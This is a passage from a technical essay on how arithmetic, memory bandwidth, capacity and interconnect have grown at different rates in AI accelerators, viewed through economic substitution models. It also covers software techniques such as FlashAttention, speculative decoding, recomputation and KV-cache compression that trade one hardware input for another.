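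Economists can also use the formula to infer something about σ from spending. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. They take this as a sign that σ between computers and everything else is below 1. But in the late 1990s the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%, and computers were getting cheaper then too. A constant σ below 1 with constant weights can't explain both periods. Presumably firms in the 1990s were finding new uses for computers fast enough to outweigh the falling prices, which amounts to a rise in α.

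Something similar happened to computing budgets in the 1970s. Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector* cites estimates that software production and other labour rose from perhaps 20% of these budgets to about 80% over the decade, as hardware became cheaper. If users needed hardware and labour in fixed proportions, hardware must have become about 24% cheaper each year relative to labour. If they could substitute some hardware for labour, its relative price must have fallen faster. Either way, a further fall in hardware prices could save users much less at the end of the decade than at the beginning.

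### When the slowdown doesn't happen

The derivation treats the weights α₁ and α₂ as constants. In the machine that works in turn, they are the FLOPs and bytes per job, and engineers work hard to reduce both. If better software cut the bytes per job by 47% every two years, data movement would speed up by 3× every two years despite the slower growth in bandwidth, and output growth would never fall below 3×. With a 20% cut every two years, growth would settle at 2× instead of 1.6×. Wulf and McKee made the same kind of assumption when they held the cache miss rate fixed.

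The workload can also change in the other direction, as when users move from short chats to coding agents with very long contexts. Each token then requires more bytes, so the weight on memory rises even if the hardware stays the same. Assuming a fixed workload makes hardware easier to measure, but it doesn't describe well what data centres do over ten years.

Economic history suggests that changes in the weights can matter more than anything else in the formula. Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines, and assume the tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.3). They estimate that if no more tasks had moved from people to machines after 1950, US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023, even with machines improving at their historical rates. The figure is rough, partly because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research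 to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. Still, it implies that the economy grew mainly because machines, the fast-improving input, took over more of the work, and only a little because they got better at the work they already did.

Aghion and colleagues describe two opposing effects in the same process. Automation raises machines' share of income by giving them more tasks, while falling prices reduce that share. In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady and the machines' share levels off at about a third, even though σ is below 1 throughout. A chip does something comparable when it recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them, which moves part of the work from memory to arithmetic. This would sustain faster growth only if engineers kept finding more work to move.

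The argument also depends on σ staying below 1 as the gap between the inputs widens. A finished chip's elasticity of 0 or 1/2 doesn't constrain the engineers who design the next one. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model the elasticity between tasks is 0.3, but the elasticity between capital and labour is higher once firms can reassign tasks between people and machines. The longer the period, the less we can infer from measurements of finished hardware about the σ that belongs in the growth formula.

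Finally, the physical version takes each input's growth rate as given. But a designer who finds that bandwidth limits most customers can spend more of the next chip's budget on memory and accept slower growth in FLOP/s. The 3× and 1.6× rates therefore partly reflect designers' choices, and they don't show how fast bandwidth could have grown if designers had given it priority.

Baumol's model already allows this kind of rebalancing, because workers can change sectors freely. If they couldn't, growth would stop immediately under fixed proportions, since additional air conditioners would have no concerts to match them. Free movement lets the economy grow for decades before the slowdown is nearly complete, but it doesn't raise the final growth rate. Similarly, in the dollar example, buyers who shift their spending toward memory can at most double their computing per dollar if memory never gets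 cheaper. If memory got 10% cheaper every year, computing per dollar would keep growing by about 11% a year.

Economists disagree about how large a slowdown to expect. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the effects of AI on 65 US industries over the next decade. It finds that the Baumol effect is small if consumers substitute readily enough between products, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries. In Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi's model of productivity growth in general, the stagnant industries never take over the economy, so future slowdowns are no larger than past ones. These estimates don't carry over directly to chips, because they depend on consumer preferences rather than a processor's technical requirements. But they do show that a σ below 1 is not enough to predict a severe slowdown.

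### Growth per chip, per dollar and in total

The choice of measure can change which input improves slowest, or greatly change that input's growth rate. An engineer comparing data sheets looks at bandwidth per chip, while a buyer with a fixed budget cares about bandwidth per dollar. For a forecast of the world's AI capacity, the total installed matters, and that also depends on how much companies spend.

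Suppose that over two years arithmetic per chip grows 3× and bandwidth per chip 1.6×, while the price of a chip rises by half. Operators then replace their old chips with twice as many new ones:

| | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 3× | 1.6× |
| Per dollar | 2× | 1.07× |
| Total installed | 6× | 3.2× |

Bandwidth grows more slowly than arithmetic in every row, because buyers get both on the same chip. But over the two years it grew 60% per chip, 7% per dollar and 220% in total. If bandwidth is the limit in each case, a single user whose model runs on one chip gets answers 1.6 times as fast, and an operator with a fixed budget can serve only 7% more requests. The industry as a whole can serve more than three times as many, because it also tripled its spending.

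Growth in spending can therefore hide a slowdown in hardware. In the earlier example, computing per dollar could never more than double. But if memory makers could supply enough at the same price, an operator that doubled its budget every year would still at least double its capacity every year, even after the lagging input had stopped almost all progress per dollar.

Measuring improvement per dollar instead of per chip can even change which input improves more slowly. Suppose a chip maker doubles the memory stacks on each chip from four to eight, without making the stacks better or cheaper, while the processor becomes 1.5 times faster at the same price. Bandwidth per chip doubles, while arithmetic per chip rises by only 50%. But a dollar spent on memory buys the same bandwidth as before, while a dollar spent on logic buys 50% more arithmetic, so bandwidth is the slower-improving input per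 dollar.

An online calculator for a Stanford course mixes these measures. It assumes annual growth of 45% in chip production, 28% in memory bandwidth, 35% in interconnect and 15% in energy capacity, and takes the lowest figure, 15%, as the growth rate of usable computing. The chip production and energy figures are totals, but the bandwidth figure describes how much each generation of chips improves. If the number of chips grew by 20% a year, total bandwidth would grow by 54%, faster than chip production. Energy growth also has to be adjusted for efficiency. If chips did 25% more computing per unit of energy every year, 15% more energy would support 44% more computing.

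The course page calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and warns that the factors aren't really independent. A larger problem, which consistent units wouldn't fix, is that Leontief's formula applies to amounts, not to growth rates. An input that grows by 15% a year but starts at twice the necessary amount isn't a constraint until the others catch up, which takes about three years if they grow by 45% a year.

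## Which input has improved slowest, and by what measure?

Arithmetic per chip has improved fastest in published estimates. The estimates differ on how far ahead it is and which input has improved slowest, mostly because they are based on different kinds of arithmetic.

### The long-run series

Gholami and colleagues derived the 3× and 1.6× rates in the earlier growth examples by fitting trends to server hardware specifications. Their baseline is the R10000, a general-purpose processor that researchers used in 1998 to train an early image-recognition network. Over 20 years, peak arithmetic rose 60,000-fold, the bandwidth of DRAM (the type of memory chip that HBM stacks) about 100-fold, and interconnect bandwidth about 30-fold. The memory capacity of a single GPU doubled every two years.

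The arithmetic figure mixes several kinds of progress, because the series starts with a general-purpose processor and ends with accelerators that multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold gain. Removing a factor of ten leaves a 6,000-fold increase, or about 2.4× every two years instead of 3×.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compares the arithmetic speed of 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 in a single number format, 32-bit. Speed in that format doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every 4 years. The uncertainty ranges for arithmetic (2.1 to 2.6 years) and bandwidth (3 to 5 years) don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. The range for capacity, 3 to 6 years, is too wide to rank it against bandwidth.

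Epoch fitted no trend for links, and the rate of improvement would depend on the kind of link. PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its accelerators, went from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, or about 1.3× every two years. Meanwhile, NVIDIA introduced its own faster link, NVLink, which gives an H100 seven times the bandwidth of PCIe.

Ma and Patterson find that 64-bit arithmetic throughput on NVIDIA GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The gap has since shrunk for 64-bit arithmetic, although they expected it to keep growing. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 33 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, about the same as the H100 without its matrix units, but Rubin has almost six times the bandwidth. Scientific simulations need 64-bit precision and AI rarely does, so NVIDIA has focused on narrower formats.

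The most recent estimate comes from Micron, one of the three big makers of HBM. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, a Micron engineer said that AI arithmetic grows about 3× every two years, while HBM bandwidth grows less than 2× (Hwang, 2026, *Micron: "AI performance bottleneck is memory"*). Micron has an interest in presenting memory as the bottleneck, but its figures are close to the older estimates.

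| Growth every two years | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, 20 years | 3.0× (mixed formats) | 1.6× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| Epoch AI, 2010–2023 | 1.8× (32-bit) | 1.4× | 1.4× | |
| Ma and Patterson, 2012–2022 | 2.4× (64-bit) | 1.8× | | |
| Micron, 2026 | about 3× | under 2× | | |

### Recent accelerators

The table below uses manufacturers' specifications for four generations of NVIDIA chips and Google's TPU v7. It gives 16-bit arithmetic speed without sparsity, and the ridge point (peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth) for both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

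| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Links (TB/s) | 16-bit ridge point | 8-bit ridge point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.04 | 80 | 0.6 | 153 | 306 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3.35 | 80 | 0.9 | 295 | 591 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8.0 | 192 | 1.8 | 281 | 563 |
| TPU v7 (2025) | 2,307 | 7.37 | 192 | 1.2 | 313 | 626 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 19.2 | 288 | 3.0 | 208 | 911 |

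From the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic throughput grew 2.3× every two years, memory bandwidth 2.1×, link bandwidth 1.7×, and memory capacity 1.5×. By these figures, memory capacity improved slowest, while memory bandwidth, the usual subject of memory-wall arguments, improved nearly as fast as arithmetic.

With so few chips, the ranking depends on the starting point. NVIDIA first sold the A100 with 40 GB of slower memory. Starting from that version, memory capacity grew 1.9× every two years, which makes links the slowest to improve, and memory bandwidth grew 2.3×, the same as 16-bit arithmetic. Some of the growth in every column comes from larger packages, since a B200 or a Rubin contains two large processor dies and an H100 only one.

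From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 5.7×, while 16-bit arithmetic throughput grew 4×. The 16-bit ridge point therefore fell by 30%, which makes Rubin better balanced than the H100 for 16-bit work that needs a lot of memory bandwidth. But the 8-bit ridge point rose by 54%.

Rubin's memory and links are slower than NVIDIA planned. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, and Hashrate Index gives its link bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s and 3 TB/s, which are 13% and 17% lower, but its main 4-bit training figure is still 35 quadrillion FLOP/s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach 22 TB/s because NVIDIA had asked for much higher speeds than the industry standard requires.

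### How much of the gap comes from number formats

Chip makers usually advertise a chip's fastest arithmetic speed, which they measure in number formats with fewer and fewer bits. Over the six years from the A100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 9.4-fold, and 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by a factor 1.4 times as large. That ratio appears to be 12 if the A100's 16-bit speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s is compared with Rubin's 4-bit training speed, which is 112 times as high.

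Epoch found that 16-bit arithmetic was on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, 8-bit 13 times and 4-bit 18 times. Gains of this size would have taken up to nine years at the historical rate of improvement in 32-bit speed.

Having fewer bits accounts for less than half of that gain. Halving the number of bits should roughly double the speed, yet going from 32 to 16 bits brought an eightfold gain. The rest came largely from matrix units, circuits that only multiply matrices, which the ordinary 32-bit figures leave out. Even 32-bit numbers ran about 5 times as fast on matrix units, in a format that drops some of their precision. Going from 16 to 8 bits and from 8 to 4 brought gains of only about 1.6× and 1.4×. However, fewer chips support the narrowest formats, so these averages cover different chips.

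Neither source of growth can continue for long at this pace. Chip makers could introduce matrix units only once, and number formats, which have already shrunk from 16 bits to 4, can halve only twice more before they reach a single bit. The 3× trend can continue for another twenty years only if arithmetic gets faster in some other way.

The gain is still real for anyone who can use the narrow formats, and it reaches memory too. A 4-bit weight takes up a quarter of the space of a 16-bit weight, so the same bandwidth delivers four times as many weights per second. A fairer comparison therefore counts weights instead of bytes, as the break-even batch in the H100 example does. At 2 FLOPs per weight, it follows from the ridge point:

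break-even batch = ridge point × bytes per weight / 2

Again ignoring the KV cache, this gives 153 requests for the A100, 281 for the B200 and 313 for the TPU v7, compared with 295 for the H100. Each chip's number is the same at 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

Rubin is the exception because its 8-bit arithmetic is more than four times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, rather than twice as fast. Its break-even batch is 208 requests in 16-bit but 456 in 8-bit or 4-bit. For a model that uses narrow formats throughout, arithmetic has therefore outpaced bandwidth by a factor of 3 since the A100. That is much less than the advertised factor of 12, but more than the factor of 1.4 for 16-bit arithmetic alone. If an operator shrinks the weights but keeps the KV cache in a wider format, the cache gains nothing from the narrower format, so the gap for attention is larger.

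### Where the memory growth came from

An accelerator's bandwidth depends on how many HBM stacks sit beside the processor, how many data pins each stack has and how fast each pin runs. An H100 has five stacks and a Rubin has eight. HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, doubled the pins per stack from 1,024 to 2,048. The two chips' total bandwidths imply that each pin went from about 5.2 to 9.4 gigabits per second. The 5.7-fold increase therefore breaks down as:

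1.6 (more stacks) × 2 (more pins per stack) × 1.8 (faster pins)

Faster pins alone would have given only 1.3× every two years. The rest came from widening the connection, which is harder to repeat because the stacks have to sit along the edge of the processor, where space is limited.

The distinction between stacks and chips probably also explains why Micron's rate for bandwidth is lower than the one in the accelerator table. Ma and Patterson list six generations of HBM, from 128 GB/s per stack in 2013 to 2,048 GB/s in 2026. That is a 16-fold rise, or 1.5× every two years, which is roughly the rate a memory maker sees. Bandwidth per accelerator has grown faster because the number of stacks per chip has also increased.

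Capacity per stack also rose 16-fold over those 13 years, as stacks went from 4 layers to 16 and the capacity of each layer quadrupled. Both are getting harder to increase. DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a single memory die every three to six years, but Ma and Patterson expect the latest fourfold gain, which began with the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, to take more than ten. Adding layers can make up for some of this slowdown, and Micron expects that stacks could pass 20 layers, but more layers pack more power into the same area and make the heat harder to remove. Rubin has 288 GB, the same as the B300, a version of the B200 with more memory.

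### Latency, and memory on the chip

Latency, the delay before requested data arrives, has improved the least. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that GPU memory bandwidth grows by a factor of two to three per generation, while memory latency "has not improved at all".

Engineers can raise bandwidth by adding parallel parts, but this doesn't reduce latency. For each read, DRAM has to open a row of cells, detect the charge in each one and send the result to the processor, and adding stacks doesn't speed up these steps. Ma and Patterson report that one HBM4 stack has 32 times the bandwidth of an ordinary DDR5 server memory module but the same latency range, 10 to 100 nanoseconds. Links between chips face an even harder limit, since a signal takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel one metre of cable.

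Chips hide much of this delay by requesting data long before they need it. To keep memory busy, the amount of data in transit must equal bandwidth times latency. With a latency of half a microsecond, an H100 needs 1.7 MB in transit and a Rubin needs 9.6 MB. Flat latency therefore makes each increase in bandwidth harder to use, particularly for small reads that depend on one another.

The start-ups Groq and Cerebras have avoided HBM by building chips that keep the model in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. SRAM holds each bit in a small circuit of transistors, so there is no faint charge to detect, and the data doesn't have to leave the chip. Designers can spread hundreds of small SRAM blocks across the processor and read them all at once, so bandwidth grows with the chip's area instead of with the number of pins along its edge. A Groq 3 chip reads its SRAM at 80 TB/s or more,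 at least four times Rubin's memory bandwidth, and HBM's growth rates don't apply to it.

The drawback of on-chip memory is its small capacity. According to Hashrate Index, a Groq 3 chip holds only about 500 MB, so a model with 70 GB of weights would fill 140 chips before storing any KV cache. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew on-chip memory, and that Cerebras and Groq both later had to add external DRAM. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq 3 chips to work alongside its Rubin GPUs.

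### Growth per dollar

Memory has done considerably worse per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI estimates the price of an A100 at $12,000 and that of a B200 at $37,000. At these prices and the specifications above, a dollar spent on a B200 buys 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on an A100, but only 1.3 times as much memory bandwidth, about the same link bandwidth, and 22% less memory capacity.

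The contrast is sharper over a longer period. Epoch AI compares NVIDIA's P100 from 2016 with its GB300 from 2025, weighting each operation by its number of bits so that operations in narrower formats count for less. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and does roughly 200 times the work, or 37 times as much per dollar. Its memory bandwidth is 11 times as high (8 TB/s against 0.73 TB/s), so bandwidth per dollar only doubled in nine years.

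These prices include NVIDIA's profit, so they may reflect the market more than memory technology. Epoch estimates the cost of a TPU v7 at about $12,000, a third of the B200's price, for nearly the same bandwidth. But HBM itself became more expensive per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025, according to Ma and Patterson, so a lower profit margin would not remove the whole gap.

### Worldwide totals

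The ranking seems to reverse for the world's whole stock of chips. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, growing 4.1× a year. It estimated that computing capacity was growing 3.3× a year, with a range of 2.7× to 4.1×. Buyers may have more than made up for slow memory.

But the 4.1× describes growth in a running total that starts from zero in 2022, according to Epoch AI's notes on the method, while the 3.3× describes growth in the amount sold each quarter. Such a total grows faster than the sales added to it because it starts so small.

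If bandwidth sales had grown by exactly 3.3× a year, beginning in the first quarter of 2022, their running total would have grown 4.3× during 2023, 3.5× during 2024 and 3.4× during 2025. An exponential trend fitted to that total over all sixteen quarters gives 4.2× a year, slightly more than Epoch's 4.1× for bandwidth. The difference between 4.1× and 3.3× is therefore not evidence that bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic.

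The mix of chips sold suggests that memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch counts capacity in H100-equivalents, using conversion rates that match the chips' 8-bit speeds. In the second quarter of 2022, the only NVIDIA chip in its sales data is the A100, which has about 3.3 bytes per second of bandwidth for every thousand 8-bit FLOP/s. By late 2025, most of NVIDIA's sales were B200s and B300s, which have about half as much bandwidth relative to their 8-bit speed. The total bandwidth of the chips NVIDIA sold must have grown more slowly than their total 8-bit speed. Nearly all of the fall in the ratio came between the A100 and the H100, and bandwidth and 8-bit speed have grown at similar rates since then.

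Either way, the difference between the inputs' growth rates is small compared with the growth in the number of chips. From the A100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic per chip grew about 1.7× a year and bandwidth about 1.45×. Total arithmetic grew 3.3× a year, which required buyers to nearly double their chip purchases each year.

That rate of buying has already slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth rate at roughly 6× for 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT, so an average that includes 2023 is a poor guide to the next few years. FLOP/s may also be a poor guide to what the new chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, while capacity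 for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6×.

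## How far can software and model design trade one input for another?

Faster hardware increases useful work proportionally only if each token keeps needing the same number of FLOPs and bytes. Programmers and model designers keep changing both numbers. Some of their methods use more of a plentiful input to save a scarce one, which economists call substitution. Others reduce the need for one input with little or no increase in the others.

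### Fast memory in place of bandwidth

The oldest exact result concerns the multiplication of two matrices that are too large for the fast memory near the arithmetic units. A program can split the product into square blocks and finish one block at a time. If the fast memory holds a block of 100 by 100 numbers, each number that arrives from slow memory takes part in 100 multiplications before the program discards it. With four times the fast memory, the block grows to 200 by 200, each number takes part in 200 multiplications, and the traffic halves. For n×n matrices and a fast memory of M numbers:

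traffic ≈ 2n³/√M

In *I/O Complexity*, Hong and Kung (1981) proved that no program for ordinary matrix multiplication can beat this by more than a constant factor. They modelled a calculation as a game in which a red pebble marks a value in fast memory and a blue pebble marks a value in slow memory. The player has only M red pebbles, and each copy between the memories counts as a transfer. The bound also covers programs that calculate the same value several times, as *The I/O Complexity of Hybrid Algorithms for Square Matrix Multiplication* points out. Spare arithmetic therefore can't make up for missing bandwidth in this task, but a larger fast memory can.

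A chip limited by this traffic finishes jobs at a rate proportional to its bandwidth times √M. Because bandwidth and memory multiply, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 1 until arithmetic becomes the limit. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin later extended the bound to data moving between processors (Ballard, Demmel and colleagues, *Minimizing Communication in Numerical Linear Algebra*), so more memory on each processor can also make up for slow links.

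Kung (1986), in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, showed that if the ratio of a processor's arithmetic speed to its bandwidth rises by a factor α, matrix multiplication needs α² times as much fast memory to stay balanced. At the long-run growth rates of 3× every two years for arithmetic speed and 1.6× for bandwidth, the ratio rises 23-fold in ten years, so fast memory would have to grow about 540-fold.

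Extra memory helps less with other tasks. If a processor's ratio of computing speed to bandwidth rises by a factor of α, sorting needs fast memory to grow from M words to M^α to keep the two in balance. A processor with 1,000 words would need a million if the ratio doubled. Kung found that no amount of extra fast memory restores the balance when a program multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because the program uses each number in the matrix only once.

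Decode for a single user is mostly matrix-vector multiplication, which is limited by memory bandwidth. Batching eases this limit by turning the vector into a matrix, so that each weight fetched from memory is used more than once. Groq and Cerebras instead keep the weights in fast memory. Kung assumed that the matrix is much larger than the fast memory, but their chips can hold a whole model in SRAM if there are enough of them.

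### FlashAttention

Attention compares each token in a text with the others, producing an N×N table of scores for N tokens. Older programs wrote this table to HBM, read it back to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1 (softmax), wrote the weights back to HBM, and read them again to combine the tokens' values.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids these trips by loading keys and values in blocks that fit in on-chip memory. It keeps a running maximum and total for each row of the table, and rescales its partial answer whenever they change. The result is exact, and the full table never goes to HBM. Training also has a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and needs the table again. The program recalculates the table on the chip, which is faster than reading it from HBM.

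Dao and colleagues measured the effect on an A100 for a forward and backward pass of attention in GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOPs) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (ms) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but cut memory traffic by 89%, to 4.4 GB, and ran 5.7 times as fast. An A100 can move that much data in less than 3 ms, so bandwidth no longer explained most of the remaining time. When Dao and colleagues made the blocks larger, traffic kept falling, but the program stopped getting faster beyond a block size of 256.

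FlashAttention's memory traffic is proportional to N²d²/M, where N is the length of the text, d is the size of an attention head and M is the size of the on-chip memory, so doubling the on-chip memory halves the traffic. Saha and Ye (2024) proved in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* that this traffic is the lowest possible, up to a constant factor, whenever M is at least d². For a head of 128 numbers, d² is about 16,000 numbers, which easily fits on a chip, so further large savings require a different calculation. Papp, Sobczyk and Zouzias (2026) showed in *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* that an approximate version of attention can make traffic grow almost linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically.

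Software can also shift work between units inside a processor. The B200 doubled the H100's matrix throughput, but each of its cores still calculates only 16 exponentials per clock cycle, and softmax needs one for every attention score. For a typical block of attention, the matrix arithmetic and the exponentials now take 1,024 cycles each, so faster matrix units alone would not speed it up. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) moves some of the exponentials to the chip's general multiply-add units, which approximate them with polynomials. With this and other changes, attention reached up to 71% of the B200's peak 16-bit speed and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as with NVIDIA's own library.

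### Recomputing and storing

The forward pass of training produces intermediate results in every layer, called activations, which the backward pass then uses. A program can save memory by storing only some of them and recalculating the rest when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this cuts the memory for activations by up to a factor of 5 and increases arithmetic by about 20%. Even repeating the entire forward pass would add about a third to the arithmetic of training, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much as the forward pass.

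Recomputation doesn't shrink the weights or the extra numbers that the training algorithm stores for each weight. It can also slow training, because arithmetic is usually the limit already, and 20% more of it can make each step 20% longer. Recomputation is worthwhile when a memory shortage would otherwise force the developer to use small batches or more chips. Developers therefore try to recompute selectively. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a training system in which programmers choose individual arrays to recompute.

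Inference operators often make the opposite trade and use storage to save arithmetic, by loading an old KV cache instead of repeating the prefill. For the 70-billion-weight model in the H100 example, each token's cache takes up 0.16 MB and saves 140 billion FLOPs. At peak speed, an H100 could recompute about 14,000 tokens, or 2.3 GB of cache, per second. Ma and Patterson put an ordinary flash card's read speed at 4 GB/s, so a single card could deliver the cache faster than the chip could recompute it.

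Storing the cache saves even more arithmetic per byte in newer models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes per token for the part of its cache that covers the whole context, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its prefill uses 8 billion weights per token, which takes about 16 billion FLOPs. Each stored byte therefore saves about 20 times as much arithmetic as in the 70-billion-weight model.

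DeepSeek's engineers still recompute one part of the cache, which holds uncompressed entries for a window of the most recent tokens. Rebuilding it exactly would require processing 40 windows' worth of tokens, one for each of the model's layers. They process only one window's worth and accept an approximate result, which they found made a negligible difference to quality. Together with the smaller main cache, this cut the cache that operators must keep on disk or in ordinary server memory to about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

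V4.1-Flash also keeps some of its knowledge in lookup tables with 196 billion numbers, which can be stored in the server's ordinary memory instead of HBM. The entries the model needs depend only on the words in the text, so the system can fetch them before the arithmetic units use them. Fetching them early hides the long delay of ordinary memory, but it wouldn't work for data whose location depends on the result of an earlier layer.

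### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, reading its weights only once. The main model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. The arithmetic spent on rejected guesses is wasted.

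If the main model accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, then k guesses yield on average this many tokens per pass:

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With five guesses, the main model processes six positions per pass:

| Chance of accepting each guess | Tokens per pass | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 3.7 | 1.6× |
| 90% | 4.7 | 1.3× |

At an 80% acceptance rate, a single user of the 70-billion-weight model on one H100 would get about 176 tokens per second instead of 48, ignoring the time spent making the guesses.

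Speculation has an advantage over batching when contexts are long. Each request in a batch has its own KV cache, but the guesses for one request all use the same cache, so the chip can read it once for all of them. In the earlier example of eight H100s serving 425 requests, a decode step took 24 ms for reading and about 4 ms for arithmetic. With five guesses per request, the arithmetic would take about 26 ms, and at 80% acceptance the system would produce more than three times as many tokens per second. Because arithmetic would then take slightly longer than reading, doubling the FLOP/s, which made no difference in the original example, would increase tokens per second by about 9%, and by more if the system also made more guesses.

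Once arithmetic is the limit, each rejected guess takes time away from other users. DeepSeek's drafting module therefore makes five guesses at a time, but the number checked depends on how busy the system is and how likely the guesses are to pass. The gain from guessing is also smaller for mixture-of-experts models at small batch sizes, because the guessed tokens use different experts, so the chip must read more weights to check them.

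### Using less of the scarce input

A second group of methods reduces the bytes a model needs without using spare arithmetic. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. Gholami and colleagues find that developers can fairly easily quantise models to 4 bits for inference with minimal loss of accuracy, which makes them up to 8 times smaller and faster. Going below 4 bits is much harder. Some data is also more sensitive to lost precision than the rest. DeepSeek, for example, stores most of V4.1-Flash's cache in 4 bits but keeps the entries for recent tokens in 8.

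In grouped-query attention, attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3-70B's 64 heads use only 8 sets, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own. Latent attention instead stores a compressed version of the keys and values. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this makes the cache up to 10 times smaller than with separate sets for each head. Using the compressed entries takes some extra arithmetic, so latent attention partly substitutes computation for memory.

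Sparse attention uses only a limited selection of earlier cache entries for each new token. DeepSeek's V4 models also merge the entries of neighbouring tokens. At a context of one million tokens, the largest V4 model needs 27% of the FLOPs per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The later V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers. Its cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of that of DeepSeek's first model.

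In the Leontief formula, Y = min(X₁/a₁, X₂/a₂), speculative decoding lowers the bytes per token, a₂, by raising the FLOPs per token, a₁. Grouped-query attention lowers a₂ and leaves a₁ about the same. If arithmetic became scarce, operators would switch off speculative decoding because it wastes FLOPs, but they would have no reason to drop grouped-query attention. Economists call changes like grouped-query attention input-saving technical progress, and they can raise output even when σ is 0.

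The difference matters for growth because substituting one input for another requires a surplus of the first. Eight H100s handling 425 requests had enough spare arithmetic to check about six times as many positions, and no more. Cutting bytes has no such limit until another input becomes scarce. At the long-run growth rates, cutting the bytes per token by 47% every two years would offset the lag in bandwidth.

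If designers made the cache ten times smaller and changed nothing else, the same eight H100s could run up to 5.5 times as fast. At 425 requests, the reading time per step would fall from 24 ms to less than 5 ms, only slightly longer than the arithmetic takes. The smaller cache would also leave room for more requests, and beyond about 500, arithmetic would become the limit at roughly 98,000 tokens per second. From then on, going faster would require faster arithmetic rather than a smaller cache.

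Progress therefore tends to come from saving whichever input is the bottleneck. When bandwidth limits decoding, engineers try to move fewer bytes, because cutting FLOPs would not speed it up. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites the strain that large caches put on HBM, disks and data transfer as a main reason for the model's design. Savings in the scarce input can offset its slower hardware improvement, whereas equally large savings across all inputs would leave it as far behind the others as before.

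Heavier use takes up part of the memory saved. A conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up 1.6 GB at the 389 KB per token of DeepSeek's first model, while a conversation of a million tokens takes up 0.9 GB at 890 bytes per token. Moving from the first to the second cuts memory use by less than half, although each token needs 437 times less. Effective compute on a fixed workload has grown greatly in this respect, even if the memory in data centres is as full as ever.

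### Changes that need more memory

Some advances in model design don't save the scarce input. Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic, but all their weights must stay in memory. Models have moved toward less arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, while chips have moved toward more. Li and colleagues calculate that the FLOPs needed per token, relative to the size of the model in memory, fell about tenfold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. Over a similar period, from NVIDIA's V100 to the GB200, the FLOP/s available per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold. The 34-fold rise probably includes the switch to narrower number formats, since in 16-bit the ratio rose only threefold from the A100 to the B200.

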